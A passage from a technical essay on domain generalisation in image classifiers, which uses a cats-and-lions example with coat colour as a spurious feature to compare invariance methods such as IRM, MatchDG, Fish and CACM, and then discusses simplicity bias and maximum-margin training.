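$P(v \mid y)$ does not depend on the domain. If the class proportions $P(y \mid d)$ don't either, the denominator, which is the overall share of animals with colour $v$, is also constant, so nothing on the right-hand side depends on the domain. Kaur and colleagues list three requirements behind many popular methods: the representation is independent of the domain, it is independent of the domain within each class, or the label is independent of the domain given the representation. Colour satisfies all three when the class proportions are the same in every domain.

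The background's distribution within the cat class, by contrast, changes completely between domains. Every cat in the indoor domain has an indoor background, and no cat in the grassland domain does.

To put numbers on this, take equal numbers of cats and lions, and let the share of cats that are tan be 10% in every training domain and 90% after the mix of breeds changes. The colour rule, which fails only on tan cats, then has the following accuracy:

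| Where the classifier is used | Cats that are tan | Accuracy of the colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors (training) | 10% | 95% |
| Grassland (training) | 10% | 95% |
| Snow, with the same breeds | 10% | 95% |
| Any background, after the breeds change | 90% | 55% |

A common test is to leave one domain out of training and measure accuracy on it. If that domain has the same mix of breeds as the training data, as in the snow row, the colour rule still gets 95% accuracy. Adding a hundred more backgrounds would not expose the rule either, unless the mix differed in some of them.

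In training, 10 out of 11 tan animals are lions, so a classifier that uses only colour learns to give a tan animal a 10/11 probability of being a lion. Its average loss is about 0.17 in training and about 1.13 after the change, whereas giving both classes even odds on every picture would give a loss of 0.69. Accuracy understates this harm because the classifier still gets slightly more than half the animals right, but it is confident about the ones it gets wrong.

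### The twelve animals taken literally

The twelve examples in the appendix of Leng and colleagues' paper only approximate this idealised case. The shares within each class are as follows:

| | Indoors | Grassland |
|---|---|---|
| Cats that are tan | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Lions with a mane | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Lions with a long face | 1 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Lions with a mane or a long face | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

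Colour therefore strictly violates the requirement, partly because the example has so few animals. Two tan cats cannot be divided so that the same fraction of the four indoor cats and the two grassland cats is tan, and placing one on each background comes closest. An exact version with the same proportions would need 36 animals.

Face length is part of the correct rule, but the share of lions with long faces differs by 50 percentage points between the backgrounds, compared with a 25-point difference in colour among cats. A method that scored each feature by how much it varied with the background would therefore rate face length as worse than colour. The answer to "does it have a mane or a long face?" is constant within each class, so it meets the requirement exactly. As in the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the individual features used by the correct rule can fail the requirement even when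 the rule's output meets it.

Relying on colour does not give the lowest training loss either. A classifier that uses the proper rule labels every animal correctly, and its average loss can be arbitrarily close to zero. One that sees only colour cannot get below 0.37, because two of the eight tan animals are cats, and one that sees only the background cannot get below 0.64. Fully minimising the loss would therefore lead the classifier away from both misleading features, even without any requirement about domains.

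### What the requirement leaves to training

The derivation proves that a classifier can use colour without violating the domain requirement, but not that training will produce such a classifier. Domain generalisation methods train a representation both to satisfy their requirement and to predict the label well. If the mane and face determine the label without error, and the network can detect both in the picture, a rule based on them satisfies these two conditions better than one based on colour. The fact that the requirement allows colour is therefore not enough to explain why a trained classifier would rely on it.

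The correlation may survive because it is perfect in the training data. If every training cat is white and no other training object is, classifying by colour gives the same answer as the proper rule on every training picture. The two rules then have the same loss and both satisfy the requirement, so neither the labels nor the domains can separate them.

Errors in reading the causal features are another reason, because they can make colour a better predictor than those features in training. Suppose the network's prediction from mane and face is right 90% of the time for each class, regardless of colour and background. Among 1,000 training animals there are 500 lions and 50 tan cats. The prediction is "cat" for 50 of the lions and 45 of the tan cats, so a tan animal predicted to be a cat is still more likely to be a lion. The most accurate classifier therefore ignores mane and face and calls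 every tan animal a lion, which gives it 95% accuracy in every training domain. After the breeds change, its accuracy drops to 55%, while the prediction from mane and face would still be right 90% of the time.

More training data or better optimisation would not prevent this failure, because the classifier already minimises its errors and satisfies the domain requirement exactly. In the slab data, which have a similar structure, the causal feature is right 90% of the time in training, while the linear feature, with its noisy values decided by a coin flip, is right 97.5% of the time. The short-faced maned lion in the twelve examples is a reading error of this kind, but it does no harm because the mane still identifies the lion.

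A third possible cause, the one Leng and colleagues rely on, is that colour may be easier to learn than the proper rule, even where that rule would give a lower loss.

### Earlier work on the object side

Leng and colleagues can claim to be first only in settings with labelled domains, because of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's elephant experiment. Research on subpopulation shift narrows the claim further.

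In 2019, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs. The misleading attribute was gender, which is a property of the person rather than the scene. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group. The same paper treats misleading backgrounds in the same way, using photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land, where ordinary training reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Leng and colleagues list this paper among recent work on domain generalisation, which is hard to reconcile with their claim to be first.

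Earlier work has also tested changes of breed. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) merged the classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, into broader ones, then trained networks on some subtypes and tested them on others. This is like asking a network to recognise Dalmatians as dogs after it has seen only poodles and terriers. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, while people did almost as well on the new subtypes. The benchmark isolates reliance on misleading features less well than the cats and lions example does, because its test subtypes are entirely new. A network may fail on Dalmatians only because it has never seen anything like them.

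In the cats and lions example, golden shorthairs appear in the training data, but no label identifies them. In medicine, this is called *hidden stratification*. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) uses the term for unrecognised subsets of cases within a coarse diagnostic label, and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

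Koh and colleagues had also combined the two kinds of shift in one test before 2022. On a satellite image dataset, they train on pictures from before a certain year and test on later ones, which is domain generalisation. They also look for high accuracy in every region of the world, which tests for subpopulation shift. However, the regions are labelled, so the dataset does not cover a subtype that nobody has recorded.

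Two papers from 2022 come even closer to this argument. In January, Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues discussed "spurious invariant features" in *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features*. These features are the same in all the training domains but change in an unseen one. Body colour fits this description well, although the paper's own example is the ground behind cows and camels. Nguyen and colleagues expect such features to disappear once there are enough domains, but colour will do so only if the mix of breeds varies among those domains.

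Nguyen and colleagues propose to filter these features out by favouring representations with low entropy within each class. Their proof assumes that the true features vary less within a class than the spurious ones, which is false for the cats and lions. With 10% of cats tan, colour has an average entropy of about 0.23 bits within a class. Mane and face together have about 0.73 bits, because the lions in the twelve examples come in three combinations. The filter would therefore rank colour above the raw causal features, although it would rank the combined answer "mane or long face" above both, because that has no entropy within a class.

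In June, a month before Leng and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues published a graph with separate nodes for the domain and for other misleading attributes, some of which are properties of the input itself. In one of their tests, both the colour and the rotation of handwritten digits changed between domains, and existing methods scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Their graph covers more kinds of attribute than Leng and colleagues' graph does, but they study shifts in which the link between attribute and label changes from one domain to another.

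The claim to be first does not hold for misleading object features in general, or for the idea that a feature can be stable across the training domains and still be spurious. It is more plausible for the combination of the two, in which the counterexample to class-conditional invariance is a property of the object that has the same distribution in every labelled domain.

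## What each family of domain generalisation methods removes and leaves

Domain generalisation methods define domain-invariant features differently, and body colour meets only some of these definitions. Suppose there are two training domains, indoors and grassland, in which all lions and 10% of cats are tan. We can then check whether a representation containing only colour satisfies each method's condition.

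Most of the methods add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$L(\Phi, w) = L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(\Phi, w) + \lambda\, V(\Phi)$$

Here $w$ predicts the label from $\Phi$, $V$ measures how far $\Phi$ violates the condition, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Using colour adds no penalty if colour satisfies the condition, and even if it doesn't, the trained model can still use colour when this lowers the classification loss by more than the penalty it adds.

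### Aligning distributions

Marginal alignment means that the features have the same distribution in every domain, whatever the class:

$$\Phi(X) \perp D$$

Kaur and colleagues list three methods built on this condition. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) penalises differences between the domains' average features, and CORAL penalises differences between their covariances. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) adds a second classifier, the discriminator, that learns to predict the domain from $\Phi$. Leng and colleagues explain that a layer between $\Phi$ and the discriminator multiplies the discriminator's gradient by a negative number. Each training step therefore improves the discriminator but also changes the features to make the domain harder to predict.

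With equal numbers of cats and lions, 55% of the animals are tan in both domains, so colour passes. Now suppose that lions make up 90% of the animals on grassland and 10% of those indoors, with 1,000 animals in each domain:

| | Grassland | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Lions (all tan) | 900 | 100 |
| Tan cats | 10 | 90 |
| White cats | 90 | 810 |
| Share of animals that are tan | 91% | 19% |
| Share with a mane or a long face | 90% | 10% |
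| P(lion given tan) | 0.99 | 0.53 |

The share of tan animals now differs by 72 percentage points between the domains, so colour fails the condition. The correct answer, "mane or long face", differs by 80 points, so it fails too. To satisfy the condition exactly, a classifier would have to call the same share of animals lions in both domains. Its error rates in the two domains would then add up to at least 80%, so its average accuracy could be at most 60%. The colour rule is 99% accurate on grassland and 91% accurate indoors. When class proportions differ this much, marginal alignment can remove colour only by also removing most of the information about the label.

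Class-conditional alignment, $\Phi(X) \perp D \mid Y$, avoids this problem by comparing cats with cats and lions with lions. CDANN does so with a class-aware discriminator, and C-MMD and C-CORAL apply the MMD and CORAL penalties within each class. In the table, 10 of 100 grassland cats and 90 of 900 indoor cats are tan, which is 10% in each case. Colour therefore satisfies the condition whatever the class proportions, and these methods cannot detect it.

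### Invariant prediction

The third condition on Kaur and colleagues' list is invariant prediction:

$$Y \perp D \mid \Phi(X)$$

The best-known method here is invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, write its objective as

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \frac{1}{|E_{tr}|}\sum_{e \in E_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde w} R^e(\tilde w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e \in E_{tr}$$

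where $E_{tr}$ is the set of training domains and $R^e$ is the average loss in domain $e$. The constraint means that a single predictor $w$ must be the best possible one in each domain separately. If it could do better in one domain by changing how it uses $\Phi$, then $\Phi$ contains something whose relation to the label depends on the domain.

Colour passes this test when the class proportions are equal but fails it with the proportions in the table above. The best prediction for a tan animal is "lion" with probability 0.99 on grassland and 0.53 indoors, so no single predictor can give both. The proper rule passes because an animal with a mane or a long face is certainly a lion in either domain. Invariant prediction can therefore reject colour where class-conditional alignment cannot. VREx, a related method that compares losses across domains, can also detect colour, because the colour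 rule is wrong on 1% of grassland animals and 9% of indoor ones.

This is a fragile way to detect a misleading feature. It relies on the probabilities differing between domains, since the best yes-or-no answer for a tan animal is "lion" in both. Balancing the classes within each domain before training, which is common practice, removes that difference. If no training cat is tan, every tan animal is a lion in both domains, so colour passes the test whatever the class proportions.

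Errors in recognising the causal features can also make the network's output for those features fail the test. Suppose the network recognises mane and face correctly 90% of the time for each class. An animal that it identifies as a lion from these features is then a lion with probability 0.99 on grassland but only 0.50 indoors. This output fails the test by slightly more than colour does. Errors in the labels would give a different result, because the same error rate would then apply to every animal with a given mane and face.

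IRM also has practical weaknesses. According to earlier work cited by Salaudeen and Koyejo, it can require about as many training domains as the misleading features have dimensions. Mahajan and colleagues observed that ordinary training drives IRM's penalty towards zero once the network classifies every training picture correctly, because the loss in every domain is then close to zero. A large network can do this by memorising the exceptions, such as the few tan cats, and the penalty then no longer discourages it from using colour.

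### Matching pictures in pairs

Mahajan and colleagues proposed comparing individual pictures instead of whole distributions. A matching function $\Omega(j,k)$ equals 1 if pictures $j$ and $k$ come from different domains and show the same object. The condition is

$$\sum_{\Omega(j,k)=1,\ d \neq d'} \mathrm{dist}\big(\Phi(x_j^{(d)}), \Phi(x_k^{(d')})\big) = 0$$

and training minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this sum. Mahajan and colleagues call the method perfect matching when the true pairs are known. They prove that with enough data, and under some further assumptions, it yields the best classifier in their causal model. One of the assumptions is that the domain affects pictures with some randomness. If each domain rotates every digit by exactly the same angle, a network can meet the condition by memorising how to undo the training angles, and then fail on a new one.

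Suppose each pair of photographs shows the same animal, once on a sofa and once on a lawn. Its coat is the same in both, so colour adds nothing to the distance between them. Exact matching therefore removes the sofa and the lawn but leaves colour, whatever the class proportions, and adding more such pairs would not change that.

Pairing a white cat with a tan one during training would penalise a classifier for relying on coat colour. Zhang and colleagues prove that a classifier does as well as possible in every new domain whose causal features appeared in training if it meets two conditions: it has the lowest possible training loss, and it gives the same prediction for any two pictures with the same causal features, however much their other features differ. But to choose the pairs, someone must already know that coat colour is not a causal feature.

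MatchDG, by Mahajan and colleagues, is a method for data that doesn't record which object each picture shows. It assumes that two pictures of the same class are closer in their causal features than two pictures of different classes. The twelve cats and lions violate this assumption if we measure distance by the number of features that differ, because the maned, short-faced lion differs from a maneless, long-faced lion in two features but from any cat in only one.

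The method has two phases. It begins by pairing each picture with a random picture of the same class from another domain. The first phase trains a representation with a contrastive loss, which pulls the members of a pair together and pushes pictures of other classes away:

$$\ell(x_j, x_k) = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(j,k)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(j,k)/\tau} + \sum_{i:\, y_i \neq y_j} e^{\mathrm{sim}(j,i)/\tau}}$$

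Here sim is the cosine similarity of two representations and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near representations from far ones. Every few epochs (passes through the data), the algorithm discards its pairs and matches each picture with its nearest neighbour of the same class in another domain. The second phase trains a new network from scratch on the classification loss plus the matching penalty, and uses the first network only to choose the pairs. Mahajan and colleagues separate the phases so that the classification loss does not interfere with the search for matches.

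Whether the representation keeps encoding colour depends on those early random pairs. Some of them join a white cat to a tan one, which discourages the use of colour. But if the representation still encodes colour when the pairs are first updated, the nearest neighbour of a tan cat will probably be another tan cat. From then on the pairs match in colour, so the penalty no longer discourages its use.

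On rotated digits, where the true pairs are known, MatchDG recovered 28.9% of them, compared with 15.8% for an ordinary network's representation. On rotated pictures of clothes, the figures were 17.9% and 2.1%. Better matches improved accuracy at unseen angles. When the digits were trained at only 30° and 45°, accuracy was 59.7% with ordinary training, 69.7% with MatchDG, and 80.4% with perfect matching. These gains come from removing the angle, which is the domain in this dataset, so they are not evidence about a feature like coat colour.

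Random same-class matching omits the search and uses random pairs throughout. Its condition is much stronger than class-conditional alignment because the representation must be the same for every picture of a class, not merely have the same distribution across domains. This penalises a representation that encodes colour, since if 10% of cats are tan and the rest are white, 18% of random cat pairs contain one of each.

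But the raw causal features do worse. If lions everywhere come in the same three combinations of mane and face as in the twelve examples, 61% of random lion pairs differ in mane, face or both. Only the combined feature "mane or long face" incurs no penalty. So random matching pushes the network towards the label itself, and it penalises colour only because the training data includes a few tan cats. Without them, colour would be constant within each class and would also incur no penalty.

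*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the opposite kind of pair, two pictures that share the misleading feature but belong to different classes. A tan cat and a tan lion would be an ideal pair, because they can't be told apart by colour. To find the misleading feature, Li and colleagues first train a network to predict a picture's domain from its features and class. They then pair each picture with the most similar one from another class, based on those features.

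Li and colleagues' method averaged 71.2% accuracy on the coloured digits of ColoredMNIST, where random label errors limit a classifier based on shape to 75%. It works there because the link between colour and label differs between the training domains, so colour helps to identify the domain. Coat colour doesn't help to identify the domain once the class is known, so the first network would learn the background, and the second step would pair cats and lions that share a background, whatever their colour.

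### Matching gradients

Gradient matching compares how training would change the classifier in each domain. If $G_i$ is the gradient of the loss in domain $i$, a positive inner product $G_i \cdot G_j$ means that a small step that lowers the loss in one domain also lowers it in the other. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, therefore minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{ERM}} - \gamma\, \frac{2}{S(S-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} G_i \cdot G_j$$

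where $S$ is the number of domains and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. Direct minimisation requires second derivatives, which are expensive to compute. Their algorithm Fish approximates it more cheaply. It copies the model, trains the copy on one batch from each domain in random order, and then moves the original part of the way towards the copy.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the idea with four binary features. The first predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every domain. Each of the others is active in only one domain, where its accuracy is 97%, and has 57% accuracy elsewhere. Ordinary training relied mostly on the features specific to the two training domains and scored 97% in training and 57% on the test domain. Fish scored 93% on both. A feature that is active in only one training domain has a zero gradient in the other, so it adds nothing to the inner product of the two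 domains' gradients. The first feature adds to it whenever both domains push its weight in the same direction.

Coat colour resembles the first feature, the one that Fish favours. Consider a classifier that starts from even odds, with a single weight on colour (+1 for tan, −1 for white). With equal numbers of cats and lions, the slope of its loss is −0.45 in both domains, so raising the weight reduces the loss in both. With the unequal proportions in the table, the slopes are −0.49 on grassland and −0.41 indoors. The product of the two domains' slopes is about 0.20 in both cases, compared with 0.25 for a weight on the correct answer. At the start of training, gradient matching therefore favours colour nearly as much as the correct answer, even with the unequal proportions, where invariant prediction would reject colour.

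The table below shows which of the two features passes each condition. Gradient matching has no strict condition, so for it "passes" means that the gradients point the same way at the start of training.

| Condition | Colour, equal classes | Colour, unequal classes | Correct answer, unequal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal alignment (DANN, MMD, CORAL) | passes | fails | fails |
| Class-conditional alignment (CDANN) | passes | passes | passes |
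| Invariant prediction (IRM) | passes | fails | passes |
| Matching photographs of one animal | passes | passes | passes |
| Random same-class matching | fails | fails | passes |
| Gradient matching (Fish) | passes | passes | passes |

Only two rows separate colour from the correct answer. One depends on unequal class proportions and the other on some cats being tan.

### The slab and chest X-ray tests

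Mahajan and colleagues compared most of these families on the slab data, where the stable feature is a pattern of bands and the misleading one is linear. Each domain had 1,000 points, and the researchers repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. The methods had the following accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 100.0 | 96.0 | 57.6 |
| DANN | 99.9 | 94.8 | 53.0 |
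| MMD | 99.9 | 95.9 | 62.9 |
| CORAL | 99.9 | 96.0 | 63.1 |
| CDANN | 99.9 | 96.0 | 55.9 |
| Random same-class matching | 100.0 | 96.1 | 59.5 |
| Perfect matching | 99.9 | 97.8 | 77.8 |

The perfect matching method paired points from the same band, as if someone had told the algorithm which white and tan cats to pair. It did far better than the other methods on the target domain. The differences among the others are harder to interpret, because ordinary training had a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

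The source accuracies suggest that even perfect matching did not remove the misleading feature. A classifier that used only the bands would score about 90% on both sources, because the bands match the label only that often. Perfect matching scored 99.9% and 97.8%, which requires the linear feature. The classifier seems to have also learned the bands, and to have relied on them when the linear feature became uninformative. That is enough when the linear feature is pure noise in the target domain, but it would be less safe if the feature's correlation with the label were reversed, as happens with coat colour when most cats are tan.

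The chest X-ray test is closer to real use. The negative images (those without pneumonia) are shifted downward in training but not at test, and this misleading feature is also closer to coat colour. Mahajan and colleagues used 800 training images and 400 test images from each of the three sources, NIH, ChexPert and RSNA, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, so unequal class proportions could not help IRM.

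The size of the shift differed between sources: 45 for NIH, 35 for ChexPert and 15 for RSNA, presumably in pixels. Within the negative class, the distance an image has moved therefore varies with the domain, and an alignment method could penalise a feature that measured it. But whether an image has moved at all does not vary within either class, so a feature that recorded only this would satisfy all the alignment conditions and invariant prediction.

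Each column below gives the accuracy, in percent, on one test source after training on the other two:

| Method | RSNA | ChexPert | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.1 | 60.9 | 53.4 |
| IRM | 57.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |
| Random same-class matching | 56.3 | 55.3 | 53.1 |
| MatchDG | 58.2 | 59.0 | 53.2 |
| MDGHybrid | 64.3 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| ERM trained on the test source itself | 73.8 | 66.5 | 59.9 |

In the RSNA test, ordinary training scored roughly 80% on its sources, NIH and ChexPert. Classifiers trained directly on those two sources without the shift reached only 59.9% and 66.5%, so the shift seems to account for roughly 15 to 20 points. A classifier that relied only on the shift would label every RSNA image positive and score 50%, not far below the 55.1% in the table.

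Neither MatchDG nor random matching could do much about this. Both pair images of the same class from different training domains, and any such pairing matches shifted negatives only with other shifted negatives, never with unshifted images. The small gains over ERM on RSNA are also close to the sampling error, which is about 2.5 points for a test set of 400 images.

MDGHybrid improved on ERM by 9.2 points on RSNA. It adds to MatchDG a second set of pairs, each consisting of an image and a copy altered by random horizontal flips and random crops. Crops, unlike horizontal flips, can move the lungs up or down in the frame. Pairing an image with its cropped copy therefore penalises features that depend on vertical position, which is the misleading feature in this experiment.

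So part of the gain may come from a fortunate choice of alteration, and Mahajan and colleagues do not separate this from the effect of matching in general. The equivalent for cats and lions would be to pair each photograph with a recoloured copy, since flips and crops would leave coat colour unchanged. The benefit was also uneven, with the hybrid gaining 4.2 points over ERM on NIH but losing 0.3 on ChexPert.

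### Why no single condition suits every attribute

The mixed results have a theoretical explanation, which Kaur and colleagues give in terms of attributes. An attribute $A$ is any property of a picture or its source that does not cause the label, such as the hospital, the lighting or the colour of a digit. They distinguish four ways in which an attribute can relate to the label, and each implies different independences for the causal features $X_c$:

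| Relation | How it arises | Main condition on $X_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The attribute varies without regard to the label | $X_c \perp A$ |
| Causal | The label affects the attribute | $X_c \perp A \mid Y$ |
| Confounded | A common cause affects both | $X_c \perp A$ |
| Selected | Data collection favours some combinations | $X_c \perp A \mid Y$ |

Independent attributes satisfy $X_c \perp A \mid Y$ as well, but the causal and confounded relations require conflicting constraints. In the causal case, the path is $X_c \rightarrow Y \rightarrow A$. The causal features predict the attribute through the label, so enforcing $\Phi \perp A$ would discard useful information. In the confounded case, the path is $X_c \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow A$, where $U$ is a common cause of the label and the attribute. The label is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it links the causal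 features to the attribute, and enforcing $\Phi \perp A \mid Y$ would penalise those features.

Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence condition is valid for all four relations, even with only one attribute. Any method that always enforces the same condition therefore fails on some dataset. Their method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), takes each attribute's relation to the label as input, derives the valid conditions from the graph, and penalises violations of them with MMD.

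One test used CACM to classify pictures of toys when lighting was a misleading attribute of the causal kind. Accuracy was 85.4% with the correct condition, which compares toys of the same class within the same domain. It fell to 79.7% without matching on domain, 76.2% without matching on class, and 72.7% without matching on either. Domain mattered because each domain contained different toys, so the causal features varied between domains.

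They also tested several methods on digits whose colour, rotation or both changed between domains, with these accuracies in percent:

| Method | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| MMD | 29.7 | 62.2 | 24.1 |
| C-MMD | 29.4 | 62.3 | 32.2 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

The methods performed almost equally when only rotation varied. When both rotation and colour varied, the best existing method reached 49.3% accuracy. CACM did better, but it received the colour of every digit as well as the domain, and domain generalisation methods are not usually given this extra information. The researchers chose every method's settings using validation data that resembled the test domain, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

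CACM could handle the cats and lions if someone recorded the coat colours. All cats in the example have the same mane and face, and all lions have the same colour, so within each class the causal features are independent of colour. Mane and face therefore satisfy the condition $\Phi \perp \text{colour} \mid Y$, but colour does not. Without the recorded colours, the only attribute available to CACM is the background. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove the influence of unobserved attributes.

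A recent alternative is to learn from the data which condition to impose. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) link each of the three standard conditions to a causal structure. Class-conditional alignment corresponds to labels that cause the features, while invariant prediction and marginal alignment correspond to two kinds of confounding. Their method, SaCRL, measures how far a representation violates each condition and gives more weight to the one the representation can satisfy while still predicting well. They report that SaCRL beats methods with a fixed condition on ColoredMNIST and reaches state-of-the-art accuracy on three standard image benchmarks.

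This choice does not help with coat colour, because all three options compare domains. If the class proportions are equal across domains, colour satisfies all three. If they are unequal, SaCRL could reject colour by selecting invariant prediction. But colour and the correct answer both satisfy class-conditional alignment, so the data do not rule out selecting that option instead. Class-conditional alignment is also the option to use under Behnam and Wang's scheme when the label causes the features, as when a photographer sets out to take pictures of cats.

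### When ordinary training is enough

Salaudeen and Koyejo sort causal graphs by whether ERM, which minimises the average training loss, gives a robust classifier. In one graph it does, by an earlier theorem for bounded features, because the misleading features carry no information about the label beyond what the stable features provide. In the other graphs the misleading features add information, so the classifier with the lowest training loss uses them.

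By this test the cats and lions are an easy case, since colour adds nothing once mane and face are known. They become a hard case if the network sometimes misidentifies the mane or the face, because colour then helps correct its mistakes. The same pictures can therefore be easy or hard depending on how accurately a network identifies these features, and the causal graph of the data does not show that accuracy.

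For the hard graphs, Salaudeen and Koyejo use the fact that stable and misleading features are independent within each class and domain. They train one extractor for the stable features and another for the misleading ones, and penalise dependence between the two extractors' outputs within a class. A shared classifier predicts the label from the stable features alone. A separate classifier for each domain uses both sets of features, so that the two extractors together capture all the relevant information. After training, only the stable feature extractor and the shared classifier are used.

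The researchers trained on all domains but one, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for each domain. The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy on the worst domain, in percent:

| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst | Two extractors, average | Two extractors, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 51.6 | 10.0 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| Spurious PACS | 57.2 | 31.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |
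| Terra Incognita | 44.2 | 35.1 | 49.2 | 40.4 |

Spurious PACS mixes cartoons and paintings so that style predicts class, and reverses the pattern between two of the domains. Salaudeen and Koyejo classify Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, as an easy case, yet empirical risk minimisation (ERM) scored five points lower on it than their method. Either the graph for easy cases does not describe these photographs, or ERM on a finite dataset does not achieve what the theorem guarantees.

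Their method needs no record of the misleading feature, so it looks more promising than CACM for coat colour. However, independence is symmetric, so if mane and face are independent of colour within each class, the penalty is equally low when the first extractor captures colour and the second captures mane and face. The shared classifier normally prevents this swap because it performs badly if the first extractor's features relate to the label differently in different domains. But when the class proportions are equal, coat colour relates to the label in the same way on both backgrounds. If the network achieves 90% accuracy using mane and face and 95% using colour, the swap would even improve the shared classifier's accuracy.

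On standard benchmarks, where the misleading features are mostly unknown, the families differ little in accuracy. In *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*, Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023) report average accuracies across three image collections of 64.3% for ERM, 65.5% for CORAL and 65.6% for Fish. They argue that no fixed penalty can remove every kind of shift, and instead add generated images to the training data, such as a painting of a cat made from a photograph, which raised the average to 66.6%. In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust (2026) summarises the benchmark evidence as showing that existing methods still do not consistently improve on ERM under uniform evaluation, partly because the structure they assume does not match the shifts that occur in practice.

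## How a classifier weighs a background cue against an object cue

Training tends to produce classifiers that use simple features and have large margins, so it can produce one that relies on coat colour even when a rule based on mane and face would give a lower training loss.

### The preference for simple features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight cuts a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature. The simplest features need one cut, while a feature with seven alternating bands needs six. One of their examples is telling white swans from bears. Colour needs close to one cut and fails only on polar bears, while shape gets almost every animal right but needs a far more complicated boundary.

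To test this preference, researchers trained four standard networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label. The networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photograph with a random one did not change their accuracy, although one of the networks reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

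In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy, while each of the banded features predicted it perfectly. Colour is likewise the less reliable feature in the cats and lions example. When the researchers left the simple feature out, networks learned the bands and scored 100% on new data. When the simple feature was included, networks scored about 95%, and their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled that feature. So a network can learn a rule that is 95% accurate even when it is able to learn a perfect one.

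A network receives pixels, and averaging their colour is much easier than recognising a mane in any position. If the network instead received the mane and the face as two numbers, "mane or long face" would be a simple rule, since one linear boundary would be enough.

Later work shows that the preference depends on the data and the training method. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In the paper's synthetic data, networks relied too heavily on a feature with 85% predictivity, at the expense of one with 90%, when the less predictive feature was 64 times as large in the input. In simple drawings of a circle and a square, a network favoured the shape that covered more pixels, even if its colour predicted the class less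 reliably. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may explain why networks use backgrounds. An animal's coat also covers more of a photograph than its face does, so the same effect could favour body colour.

The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule $p$ has a total cost of

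$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Suppose colour is right 95% of the time, which costs about 0.29 bits per label, and a perfect rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe. The perfect rule then becomes the cheaper one at about 35,000 pictures. In experiments with coloured digits, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

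More data helps if the causal features predict the label best. Otherwise it can hurt, because a large dataset also gives the classifier enough evidence to learn complicated but unreliable cues.

The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, also affects the outcome. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared stochastic gradient descent, which tends to learn the strongest feature first, with Muon, a newer method that learns features at similar rates. Their training pictures contained a handwritten digit and a single pixel whose position indicated the answer. Gradient descent produced the network that was better at reading the digit alone when the pixel was faint, but Muon did when the pixel was bright. Even the result with digits and photographs does not always hold. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*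 (2026) reports that networks do attend to the photograph when only the top-ranked components of what they learn are used as features.

### The maximum-margin solution

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the margin of an example is $y\,w^\top x$, which is positive if the prediction is right. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if some linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent on the usual logistic loss turns the weights towards the direction of

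$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n w^\top x_n \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } n.$$

This is the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Late in training, those examples supply almost all the gradient, so each step moves the boundary away from them.

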